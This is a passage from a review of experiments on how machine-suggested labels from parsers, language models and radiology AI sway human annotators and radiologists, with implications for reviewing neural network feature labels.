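Three other studies are more favourable to correcting. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) varied the quality of the suggestions by training eight versions of the same tagger on between 10 and 37,990 sentences, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Their two annotators knew linguistics well but were not linguists or native speakers of English, and were new to the Penn Treebank's tags. Both tagged 50 sentences from scratch and later corrected the tagger's output for the same sentences, half of them tagged by the best version and half by the second-worst.

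| Annotator | Tagger's accuracy | Annotator's accuracy from scratch | Annotator's accuracy when correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| More accurate | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Less accurate | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with both taggers, and by three points with the good one. The more accurate annotator's score stayed about the same with the good tagger but fell by over two points with the poor one. Fort and Sagot found those errors so obvious that they blamed a lapse in concentration, and both annotators said they had concentrated more when they worked from scratch. Each half had only about 500 words, so the drop amounts to about 12 words. Still, any decline is surprising, because the annotators had already tagged these sentences once, which should have made the second round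 easier.

The more accurate annotator also made more systematic mistakes with the best tagger's suggestions than from scratch, when the mistakes were scattered. The systematic ones were typically past participles marked as adjectives, as the tagger tended to do. A new tagger trained on such data would learn to make the same mistakes, whereas scattered errors partly cancel out.

Correcting the best tagger's output took each annotator about 2.5 minutes per ten sentences, compared with 7.5 and 11.5 minutes when they worked from scratch. Only the worst tagger slowed them down significantly. Even a tagger trained on just 50 sentences, with 81.6% accuracy, saved almost as much time as the best one.

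In *Influence of preprocessing on dependency syntax annotation*, Skjærholt (2013) timed two trained linguists as they annotated dependency trees for 2,354 sentences from Norwegian newspapers. They received the sentences in blocks of ten, each already parsed by one of three parsers or by a baseline that attached every word to the one before it, and didn't know which had been used. The weakest parser, trained on Danish, got the head and relation right for 47% of words, and its blocks took half as long to annotate as the baseline's. The best parser, trained on Norwegian, got 84% right and halved the time again.

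Skjærholt had no gold standard for the finished trees, so he could only measure how often the two linguists agreed on the sentences they had both annotated. Agreement on head and relation was 94.0% with the Danish parser, 94.4% with a Swedish one and 95.3% with the Norwegian one. Skjærholt noted that this rise could mean better annotation or more bias towards the parser. On the baseline, which comes closest to working from scratch, the linguists agreed on 99.1% of words. If the parsers had anchored them, we would expect lower agreement on the baseline, but both linguists annotated only ten sentences with it. The study is good evidence that parsers save time, but it provides little evidence about how they affect the quality of the annotation.

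*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that correcting a parser's output can be harmless. Four annotators built dependency trees for eight Czech texts of 1,250 words. For each text, two annotators worked from scratch and the other two corrected a parser's output. Nobody worked on the same text twice, which removes the practice problem in Fort and Sagot's design. The parser was among the best for Czech and assigned the right head and relation to about 91% of words in a sample from the same source.

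Without other aids, people who corrected the parser's output got 95.0% of heads and relations right, and people who worked from scratch got 94.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. Agreement on relations (Cohen's kappa) was 0.99 for people who corrected and 0.96 for people who worked from scratch. Mikulová and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to the parser's influence on the annotators' judgment, so they accept that it anchored the annotators but deny that this lowered quality.

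They also tried adding automatic checks for breaches of the guidelines and a separate manual analysis of the same sentence, shown beside the tree. With both aids, accuracy rose to 96.6% for people who corrected the parser's draft and 96.8% for people who worked from scratch, so the aids made more difference than the draft did. The checks alone had no clear effect. Over all four combinations of aids, accuracy averaged 95.9% with the parser's draft and 95.3% without it.

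### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Marcus, Fort and Sagot, and Mikulová each compared one person correcting with one person working from scratch. Berzak and colleagues compared one person correcting with two people, one annotating from scratch and one reviewing. Correcting a good program's output can be better than a single unaided attempt but worse than an unaided attempt that a second person has checked. The better method may therefore depend on whether a project can assign one person or two to each item.

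The tool's accuracy also matters, especially relative to its user's. Fort and Sagot's best tagger was more accurate than their weaker annotator, who gained from following it, but less accurate than their stronger one, who didn't. Berzak and colleagues' parsers were trained on web text and scored only 82% on learners' essays, so reviewers saw about twice as many wrong suggestions as Mikulová and colleagues' annotators did. Newer parsers may be harder to beat. In *THIVLVC* (2026), two annotators judged 300 places where a new Latin parsing system differed from an existing human standard, without knowing which answer was which. They preferred the same answer in 167 cases, choosing the system's in 89 and the human one in 78. The system's output was unedited, so this doesn't measure anchoring, but it shows that judges won't always prefer the human answer as they did in 2016.

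The studies also judged quality differently. Berzak and colleagues had judges compare finished labels blind. Mikulová and colleagues built their gold standard from all four annotations of each text, and the people who set the guidelines settled the disagreements. If both correctors kept a parser error that both unaided annotators avoided, the disagreement would have been reviewed, but with two annotations containing the error. A mistake made by someone working from scratch would usually have appeared in only one. If this difference influenced the decisions, the gold standard slightly favoured correcting. The procedure is still reasonable, because half of the annotations came from people who had never seen the parser's output, and any bias from this source is probably small.

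Training does not seem to explain the conflict. Fort and Sagot cite a 2009 study of Hindi and Bangla in which suggestions influenced untrained annotators more than trained ones. But Berzak and colleagues' annotators had months of full-time practice and still adopted about a third of the parser answers they would otherwise have rejected. In Fort and Sagot's own study, the annotator who lost accuracy was the one with previous tagging experience.

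The most useful finding for feature labels is that suggestions can influence annotators without making their work worse. Reviewers who follow a good labelling pipeline may lose little accuracy, like Mikulová and colleagues' annotators, but still make the pipeline look more accurate than it is, as happened with the Turbo and RBG parsers.

People may also check good suggestions less carefully. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025) had two annotators correct the same texts in an Alsatian dialect, starting from different tools' suggestions, and then discuss their differences to reach a final version. If one annotator adopted an error, it was therefore likely to show up as a disagreement. Mistral Large, a general-purpose language model, produced the most accurate tags, which matched the final version for 89% of words. Before the discussion, the annotators' tags matched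 Mistral's for 92–93% of words, so on balance they had kept roughly 30% of its wrong tags until then. The figure was about 16% for the two least accurate taggers, and below 10% for heads and relations, where all the tools did much worse.

These percentages come from rounded figures, and the study had no unaided condition, so they don't distinguish adopted errors from mistakes the annotators would have made anyway. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that the annotators adapted their effort to the quality of the suggestions and did not accept them uncritically. But the researchers also suspect that the annotators relied too much on the part-of-speech tags, which may have seemed good enough to leave alone.

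## Experiments in which people reviewed a language model's labels for texts open to interpretation

A remark about why somebody got vaccinated is harder to label than a word's part of speech, because it may point to several motives and readers may disagree about which ones count. Social scientists call tagging such material qualitative coding, and the list of tags and definitions a codebook. Describing a neural network feature is more like this work than like parsing, since in both more than one answer is defensible. Language models now often suggest the tags, and several experiments since 2024 have measured how seeing the suggestions changes people's choices.

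### Crowdworkers who tagged conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran the experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 350 online workers. The workers tagged 400 excerpts from recorded group discussions. Half came from a New York series on community resources and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and half came from a Boston series held before the city's 2021 mayoral election. The New York codebook had 20 tags under seven themes, and the Boston codebook had 41 tags under nine. Five workers tagged each excerpt and could choose any tags that applied, or none. Each worker took part in only one condition and tagged about 20 excerpts.

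The researchers tested four conditions with the New York excerpts. One group saw only the excerpt. A second group also saw a list of GPT-4's tags headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI". The fourth group received an answer form with GPT-4's tags already highlighted. The researchers also repeated the "Suggested tags" condition with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and then with GPT-4's suggestions for the Boston excerpts.

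A tag counted as the crowd's answer if at least three of the five workers chose it. The New York crowd chose 40% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions and 81–87% with suggestions, depending on the format. By the adoption-rate formula, the suggestions led the crowd to choose roughly 70–80% of the GPT-4 tags it would otherwise have left out.

The rate for individual workers was lower, because a majority vote amplifies a shared influence. Suppose each worker has a 45% chance of choosing a tag unaided and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested, which is an adoption rate of 0.45. The chance that at least three of five workers choose the tag then rises from 41% to 84%, which would appear as an adoption rate of 0.73. Researchers often collect several answers per item so that individual errors cancel out, but this works only if the errors are independent. When everyone has seen the same suggestion,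 adding workers can strengthen its influence on the final label.

The default effect can't explain most of the shift, because overlap still rose to at least 81% with the plain list, which left the answer form empty. It may have added something, since all five workers agreed on 38% of GPT-4's tags when the form came pre-highlighted, compared with 8% without suggestions. In this experiment, an unattributed list influenced people about as much as one labelled as coming from AI. Trust in machines can matter in other tasks, though. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with more negative attitudes towards AI corrected its suggestions more often. The remaining explanations for the shift are anchoring in the narrow sense, or a reasonable belief that whoever wrote the list knew the codebook better than a newcomer did.

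The workers don't seem to have been careless. Each answered two check questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier test had agreed. The overall failure rate was 11.6% and did not differ significantly between conditions. The workers adopted most of the suggestions despite finding them only fairly good, with an average rating of 1.24 on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2 (helpful and accurate overall).

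Workers took longer when they had suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without suggestions, 66 seconds with the pre-highlighted form and 78 seconds with the plain list. Some of the extra time went on rating the suggestions, which only the aided groups had to do. The aided New York groups also felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the community's concerns better, although they did no better on the check questions.

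### How reviewed labels raised the model's score

Researchers usually evaluate a model's tags against human ones with a measure called F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's tags that also appear in the human standard, and recall is the share of the standard's tags that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose 20 excerpts have a tag in the standard and the model assigns it to 30, with 10 in common. Precision is 0.33, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.4. If reviewers then look at the model's 20 unmatched tags and accept 12 of them, the standard grows to 32 tagged excerpts, 22 of them shared with the model. F1 rises to 0.71 even though the model's output hasn't changed.

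Schroeder and colleagues found a rise of about this size. GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 New York tags was 0.47 when the unaided crowd supplied the standard and 0.79 when the crowd that had seen GPT-4's plain list supplied it. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The increase varied greatly from tag to tag:

| Tag | GPT-4's F1, unaided standard | GPT-4's F1, reviewed standard |
|---|---|---|
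| Discussion of the post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Stress, fear and uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships (community organisations) | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Health education and support (community organisations) | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Agreement between the crowd and GPT-4 rose most where it had been lowest, since the suggestions had little to change where the two already agreed. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that for some tags, such as "Health education and support", GPT-4 was applying a different concept from the crowd's. If so, reviewers who accept its suggestions also adopt its concept, and the reviewed labels no longer reflect what the unaided crowd understood the tag to mean.

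Suggested labels can change a study's findings as well as the model's score. The New York codebook lists three personal motives for getting vaccinated. Without suggestions, the crowd found "Basing decisions on data" in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, by far the fewest of the three. With GPT-4's plain list, the crowd found it in 19, as often as "Getting back to normal". A health department reading the unaided results would conclude that hardly anyone mentioned data as a reason. The reviewed results, in which people had approved every tag, would suggest that data deserves as much attention as the wish for normal life.

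### Experts who looked for topics

Crowdworkers have little stake in the material and no special knowledge of it, so they may be unusually easy to influence. In a 2024 study, Choi and colleagues instead had experts label the topics of documents on AI policy. The experts agreed with the model's labels 43.9% of the time when they worked without suggestions and 71.5% of the time when they saw the model's suggestions, which implies that they adopted about half of the labels they would not have chosen on their own.

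Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) adapted that design in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* to the improvement plans that American school principals write each year. They also added a condition in which analysts received the model's suggestions with a warning about anchoring and an instruction to be sceptical. Six analysts labelled 12 plans using a fixed list of 13 topics, and each analyst worked in all three conditions, with different plans in each.

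| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model's labels | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Warning analysts about anchoring barely reduced the implied adoption rate, from 0.41 to 0.37. Analysts worked fastest when warned, which doesn't suggest that the warning made them more careful. But all six went through the conditions in the same order, with the warned condition last, so practice may explain the speed. Practice could also have made the analysts agree more with one another, although it is less obvious why it would make them agree more with the model.

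An earlier stage of the same study is more like writing a feature label, because the analysts had to come up with the topics themselves. All six read the same 11 plans. Two worked alone, two started from the model's list of eight topics, and two started from that list and the warning. Each pair then agreed on its own list. The unaided pair produced 15 topics, many of them specific to schools. The aided pairs produced 8 and 11, and their topics tended to be broader and closer to the model's. Seven of the warned pair's topics matched the model's, compared with three of the unwarned pair's.

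With only two people in each condition, these differences could easily reflect who was in which pair. The meeting where all six analysts combined their lists is more informative. They threw out two of the model's topics, "Education" and "School Improvement Planning", as too broad to be useful. Five of their 13 final topics, including attendance and classroom environment, were not on the model's list. The group could recover what the model had missed partly because some members had never seen the model's list.

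Suggestions appear to have had less influence on experts doing a more factual task. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied trained coders of the Global Terrorism Database, who read news reports and record details such as the country, the target and the number of deaths. The coders filled in nine variables for 212 sets of reports, with or without answers from a small OpenAI model. They used the model's answers about 60% of the time and worked 25% faster with them.

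That 60% includes answers the experts would have given anyway, so it is not an adoption rate in the sense used here. Experts who couldn't see the model's answers matched them more than 55% of the time. Matches were counted differently for the two figures, so comparing them doesn't give a precise adoption rate, but they are close enough to suggest that the coders mostly used answers they already agreed with. Coders also used the model's answers more when the codebook defined the variable clearly. They took its answer 92% of the time for the country, but only 40% for the location, which could mean anything from a region to a particular building. Vague questions therefore don't necessarily make people more dependent on the machine, since experts may replace its suggestion with their own reading.

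In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), the same group of annotators labeled social media comments about the housing market, first by themselves and later by correcting a language model's labels. Agreement was much higher in the second round. The distribution of labels changed significantly, as did which labels occurred together. The two rounds used different comments, but the model's own labels did not shift in a similar way between them, so the difference in comments is unlikely to explain the changes. Practice could still explain them. The small study in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, which ran its two rounds in the opposite order, found little difference.

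### Agreement on timing and agreement on meaning

An overall agreement figure can hide what people have come to agree about. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, examined the components of agreement separately in a pilot study of ambiguous video, much of it resembling surveillance footage. Annotators marked when each event began and ended, said what it was and judged whether it was normal. The AI suggestions came from a system built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rather than from a language model.

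Eighteen university volunteers each labelled ten clips, five with suggestions and five without. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions, and nobody saw the same clip twice. Suggestions cut the average time per clip by 23%, from 190 to 146 seconds. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

Most of that increase seems to have come from timing. The spread in annotators' start times for the same event fell by about a quarter, and the spread in end times by about 40%. The variety of labels for what was happening and the split between normal and abnormal hardly changed. The suggestions in this study therefore seem to have largely preserved disagreements over interpretation, such as whether a clip shows a scuffle or friends playing, which may be worth keeping. Little is lost when suggestions reduce disagreement over whether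 a scuffle ended at 12 or 14 seconds.

The annotators left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and changed the label of about half, but they deleted none. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that people can edit a suggestion heavily and still work within its structure. An annotator who adjusts the edges of a suggested event and renames it has still accepted that there was an event to mark. Someone revising a feature label could likewise change its wording but keep the assumption that the feature has a single meaning.

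The study also compared each person's annotation with a consensus of all six annotations of the clip. Annotations made with suggestions matched the consensus about as well (0.64) as those made without (0.63). This is only weak evidence that the suggestions didn't sway the annotators' judgment, because the consensus included annotations made with suggestions. A consensus of only unaided annotations would have been a better test.

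### Improvement or homogenisation

None of these experiments had true answers against which to score both the aided and the unaided labels. A shift towards the model's labels may therefore mean that people noticed things they would have missed, or it may reflect homogenisation, in which people who would have read a text differently all adopt the model's reading, whether or not it is better.

Model suggestions might improve people's labels, because unaided labels can be unreliable. The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* had a long list of tags to consider, and in a preliminary test their agreement on most tags was only low to medium. Someone who has read a dozen excerpts may stop looking for a rare tag. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an expert reviewed cases where a language model and human annotators had disagreed about the attributes of a text's speaker. When the annotators had given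 a label, it was nearly always right, but for most attributes they had missed many cases, often about half. For example, they missed an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which the model had tagged correctly. The expert reviewed only disputed cases, so the annotators presumably did better over the whole collection. Still, GPT-4 may have drawn attention to passing references to data that the vaccination crowd had overlooked, and 19 could be closer to the truth than 4.

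Blind comparisons also show that people don't always prefer human labels. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), four evaluators chose between short codes written by experienced researchers and codes written by a language model, without knowing which were which. They picked the model's in 58 of 95 choices and praised its codes as concise, specific and well formulated. That praise is a reason for caution, because a neatly worded label, whether for a text or a neural network feature, can fit no better than a clumsy one.

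*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of human and model labels. Three trained coders and five language models separately applied a 72-item codebook to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant, without seeing any suggested labels. On average, two people shared 52% of all the codes that either had given a message, compared with 30% for a person and a model. The models therefore did worse by the usual standard of agreement with human coders.

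An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then compared pairs of code sets without knowing their sources. When comparing a human's set with the model's, the researcher preferred the human's 265 times and the model's 250 times, a difference well within chance. For some codes, the researcher rejected a reading that the human coders shared. When only one side had applied the code for skills in English language arts, the researcher endorsed it 61% of the time if the model had applied it and 30% if a person had. The human coders had agreed with each other partly because they were all too reluctant to use that code.

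These results weaken the assumption that labels get worse when they move away from the unaided human answer. But the same study supports the concern about homogenisation. For 15 codes, the judge clearly preferred the human coding. For example, the judge endorsed the code for teaching materials tailored to different levels of ability 86% of the time when a person had applied it and 27% when a model had. Of the codes that people assigned, 32% were not proposed by any of the five models. If the coders had started from a model's list and mostly edited it, they might never have recorded some of these codes.

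The models' agreement with each other adds to this concern. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against the unaided crowd's. The models in Liu and colleagues' study also generally agreed with each other more than with people. Replacing one model's suggestions with another's may therefore shift people's labels in much the same direction. This does no harm if the models are right where they agree, but if they make the same mistake, projects that use different models could all reach the same wrong conclusion and appear to confirm each other.

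Losing variety in people's readings is a drawback even when the model's reading is as good as the human one. Some qualitative researchers want several people to read the same material because they expect to learn from the differences. Francis and colleagues describe the convergence in their housing study as "an erosion of human subjectivity". Disagreement about a feature's label can also be evidence about the feature. If one researcher labels the buffer feature "things that protect" and another labels it "words beginning with buff", their disagreement suggests that the examples contain two patterns. If both start from the narrow label and edit it slightly, they will agree, and nobody will have a reason to recheck examples such as *Buffy*.

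Which account fits better probably depends on the model and the people. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the judge preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of decided pairs, but GPT-4o in only 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Schroeder and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 older than any of these, so most of the tags their crowdworkers adopted from it were probably not corrections, though untrained crowdworkers' tags need more correction than those of trained coders. Suggestions from a current frontier model are more likely to improve reviewers' labels. How much more likely is unclear, because the comparison relied on one person's judgments about one codebook, and another expert might have preferred the coders' labels.

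If reviewers change a feature label after seeing a suggestion, researchers can compare how well the two versions do on a test such as detection. Labels for vaccination motives can't be checked this way, because no further measurement will show whether a speaker was really "basing decisions on data". An experiment on anchoring in feature labelling could therefore distinguish improvement from homogenisation more clearly than any of these studies did, provided that it had an unaided condition.

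## Experiments that planted wrong suggestions, in radiology and in routine annotation

Experimenters who plant a wrong suggestion know that anyone who accepts it has made a mistake, which nobody could know in the studies of vaccination motives and school plans. Planted errors therefore help measure w, the share of wrong suggestions that people approve. Most of these experiments come from radiology, where a panel of specialists, a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can establish the right answer.

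### Mammograms with suggested categories

Radiologists summarize a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, with a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means nothing looks abnormal, 2 means a harmless finding, 3 means a probably harmless finding that needs an early follow-up, 4 means a suspicious finding, and 5 means a finding that is very likely cancer. Categories 4 and 5 normally lead to a biopsy.

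Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last column is the average of the first two, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

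| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the very experienced radiologists did slightly better than that. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

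These figures give only an upper limit on w, because a radiologist who chose a wrong category did not necessarily choose the suggested one. The inexperienced group accepted at most about 80% of the wrong suggestions.

The radiologists also rated all 50 mammograms with the system's help, so the experiment did not measure their unaided accuracy. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If they would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly on their own, and the two sets were equally hard, then wrong suggestions spoiled 72% of the answers they would have got right, and right suggestions corrected 32% of those they would have got wrong. If they would have rated only 30% correctly on their own, the figures are 34% and 71%. The published results fit both cases, so they do not show whether the gap came mostly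 from the harm or from the benefit.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out further limits of the study. The system was simulated, it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate how large the effect is in routine screening.

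### Explanations and warnings

In a pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers tested whether explanations or a change of attitude would weaken the effect. They asked 92 radiologists to rate both breasts in 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong, much like the less experienced groups in the earlier experiment.

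One part of the study varied the explanations. Some radiologists got only the suggestion, some also got a heatmap marking the suspicious area, and some got the suggestion, the heatmap and a bar chart of the attributes that had supposedly led to the suggestion. In the other part, some radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, and others watched no video. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly affected the radiologists' errors. The bar charts had little chance to help, because radiologists looked at them for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. They opened the heatmap in 83% of cases, but a heatmap for a wrong suggestion can draw attention to the wrong place.

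The radiologists had to click a button to see each suggestion, and did so for 84% of the mammograms. They were right 65% of the time when they looked at the suggestion and 61% when they didn't. This comparison is a poor substitute for an unaided condition because the radiologists chose when to look, and their correct answers without looking were mostly for clearly normal or clearly abnormal breasts.

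The same radiologists also rejected correct suggestions. When they disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time. Overall, 64% of their decisions were correct, compared with 73% of the suggestions. Almost half of the ratings that were too high came from radiologists who had seen a correct suggestion and chosen a higher rating.

Whether people think advice comes from a machine may not matter much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whichever label it had. Much of the effect could therefore be ordinary anchoring or deference to a colleague, so "automation bias", the term most of the radiology literature uses, may be misleading.

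### Real mistakes, read with and without help

Experimenters can also use a real system's mistakes, which removes the worry that invented errors are unrealistic, and include more of them than a reader would normally see. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from England's public breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. The system had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

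Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. By the adoption-rate formula, a reader who would have found such a cancer unaided followed the AI in missing it roughly 45% of the time. Eye-tracking showed that readers also paused on slightly fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47).

The AI's false alarms, however, seem to have made readers more accurate. They correctly cleared 39% of these healthy women with the AI, compared with 21% unaided. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, includes an example that may explain why. The AI had marked three regions of a normal mammogram, but with suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in that mammogram unaided, but only two did with the AI.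 The low scores, or the lack of marks elsewhere, may have reassured them.

Another explanation is that readers were less willing to call women back in the second round. That would lower their success on missed cancers and raise it on false alarms, whatever the AI had marked. Since all ten read unaided first, the study can't rule this out.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a larger Swedish study, found a similar shift. Three radiologists assessed mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two readers assessed each mammogram and discussed any that either had flagged. They did this first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The table shows how many women the readers recalled for further tests and how many the AI flagged on its own.

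| | Women with cancer (of 379) | Healthy women (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 307 | 124 |
| Radiologists with AI | 284 | 53 |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 |

When the radiologists could see the AI's results, their pattern of decisions moved towards the AI's on both measures. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Their share of right decisions rose from 74% to 80%, but whether that is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary recalls must be avoided to justify one missed cancer.

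Most of the changes came in doubtful cases. The two readers changed a mammogram from suspicious to normal 168 times between the sessions and from normal to suspicious only six times. In 161 of the 168 cases, they had rated the mammogram 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, the lowest rating they usually flagged. They were right to change their minds in 111 of the 168. The more experienced reader, who was the same radiologist throughout, changed assessments more often than the less experienced one, so experience did not offer the protection it did in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

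Evidence from routine practice also suggests that people are less likely to question a machine when it reports finding nothing. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists using an AI system that looks for blood clots in the lungs accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Yet later scans were more likely to support their decisions when they overruled a negative than when they overruled a positive. In feature labelling, the nearest equivalent to a missed cancer is a label that leaves out part of what the feature responds to, as the narrow buffer label leaves out *Buffy*.

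### Residents and their training

Two studies from 2026 tested radiology residents, who are doctors still in training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with the statement "AI estimated malignancy risk: XX%". Every case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a wrong one. The researchers randomly assigned each resident to one of two sets of reports, so that both versions of a case were used but nobody saw the same case twice. Differences in difficulty between cases therefore can't explain the results, though they might in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

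Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%, among residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation.

The advanced residents seem to have recognised the wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's figure was 5 when it was reasonable and 1 when it was wrong. For the early-stage residents, it fell only from 4 to 3. But the planted errors were large. Each put the case in a different risk band and differed from the reasonable estimate by at least 33 percentage points. The written reports also described the findings, so an experienced resident only had to notice that the description and the number didn't match. Smaller errors, or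 real images, might have misled more of the advanced residents. The study had no unaided condition, so the early-stage residents' true adoption rate is unknown.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, used a real AI system and did not select cases for its errors. Ten residents rated 223 breasts unaided. Four weeks later they saw the images again, along with their own first ratings and the AI's output. They changed their BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings, 125 times upwards and 91 times downwards. With the AI's output, they identified 82.3% of the breasts that two experts judged to be category 4 or 5, up from 72.0% unaided.

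Most of the changes were improvements, but some of the benefit may come from looking twice, since no group did a second reading without AI. The residents' own first answers may also have anchored them, as Cîrlig and colleagues note, so the low rate of change is weak evidence of how they would have used AI output from the start.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The largest of these radiology experiments found the opposite error. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, then compared the diagnoses with those of five experienced specialists. The AI gave the probability that the patient had each of several conditions, rather than suggesting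 an answer.

The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it. The radiologists' own probabilities moved towards the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. Seeing the predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also improved their accuracy when they were uncertain and reduced it when they were confident.

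Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. The first, which they call automation neglect, is to give the AI's prediction less weight than it deserves relative to one's own information. In a simplified form of their model,

final odds = own odds × L^b

Here L is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is for a patient with the disease than for one without it, and b is the weight the radiologist gives the prediction. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4, and L is 8. With full weight (b = 1), the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With half weight (b = 0.5), the probability is 41%.

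The second error is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading, though both come partly from the same image. If the prediction rests largely on a shadow that the radiologist has already noticed, it adds less new evidence than it seems to. Perhaps L should be only 2, which gives a probability of 33%. In that case, the radiologist who used an L of 8 at half weight and arrived at 41% has moved too far, despite being reluctant to trust the AI. Automation neglect alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it, as Agarwal and colleagues show, but double counting the shared evidence can make them worse off.

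A reviewer of feature labels could easily make the second error. A labelling model might write "buffers and barriers" from a feature's strongest examples, and the reviewer might then find that the label fits those examples. That is mostly the same evidence seen twice, though it may feel like independent confirmation. Checking the label against weaker examples would add more.

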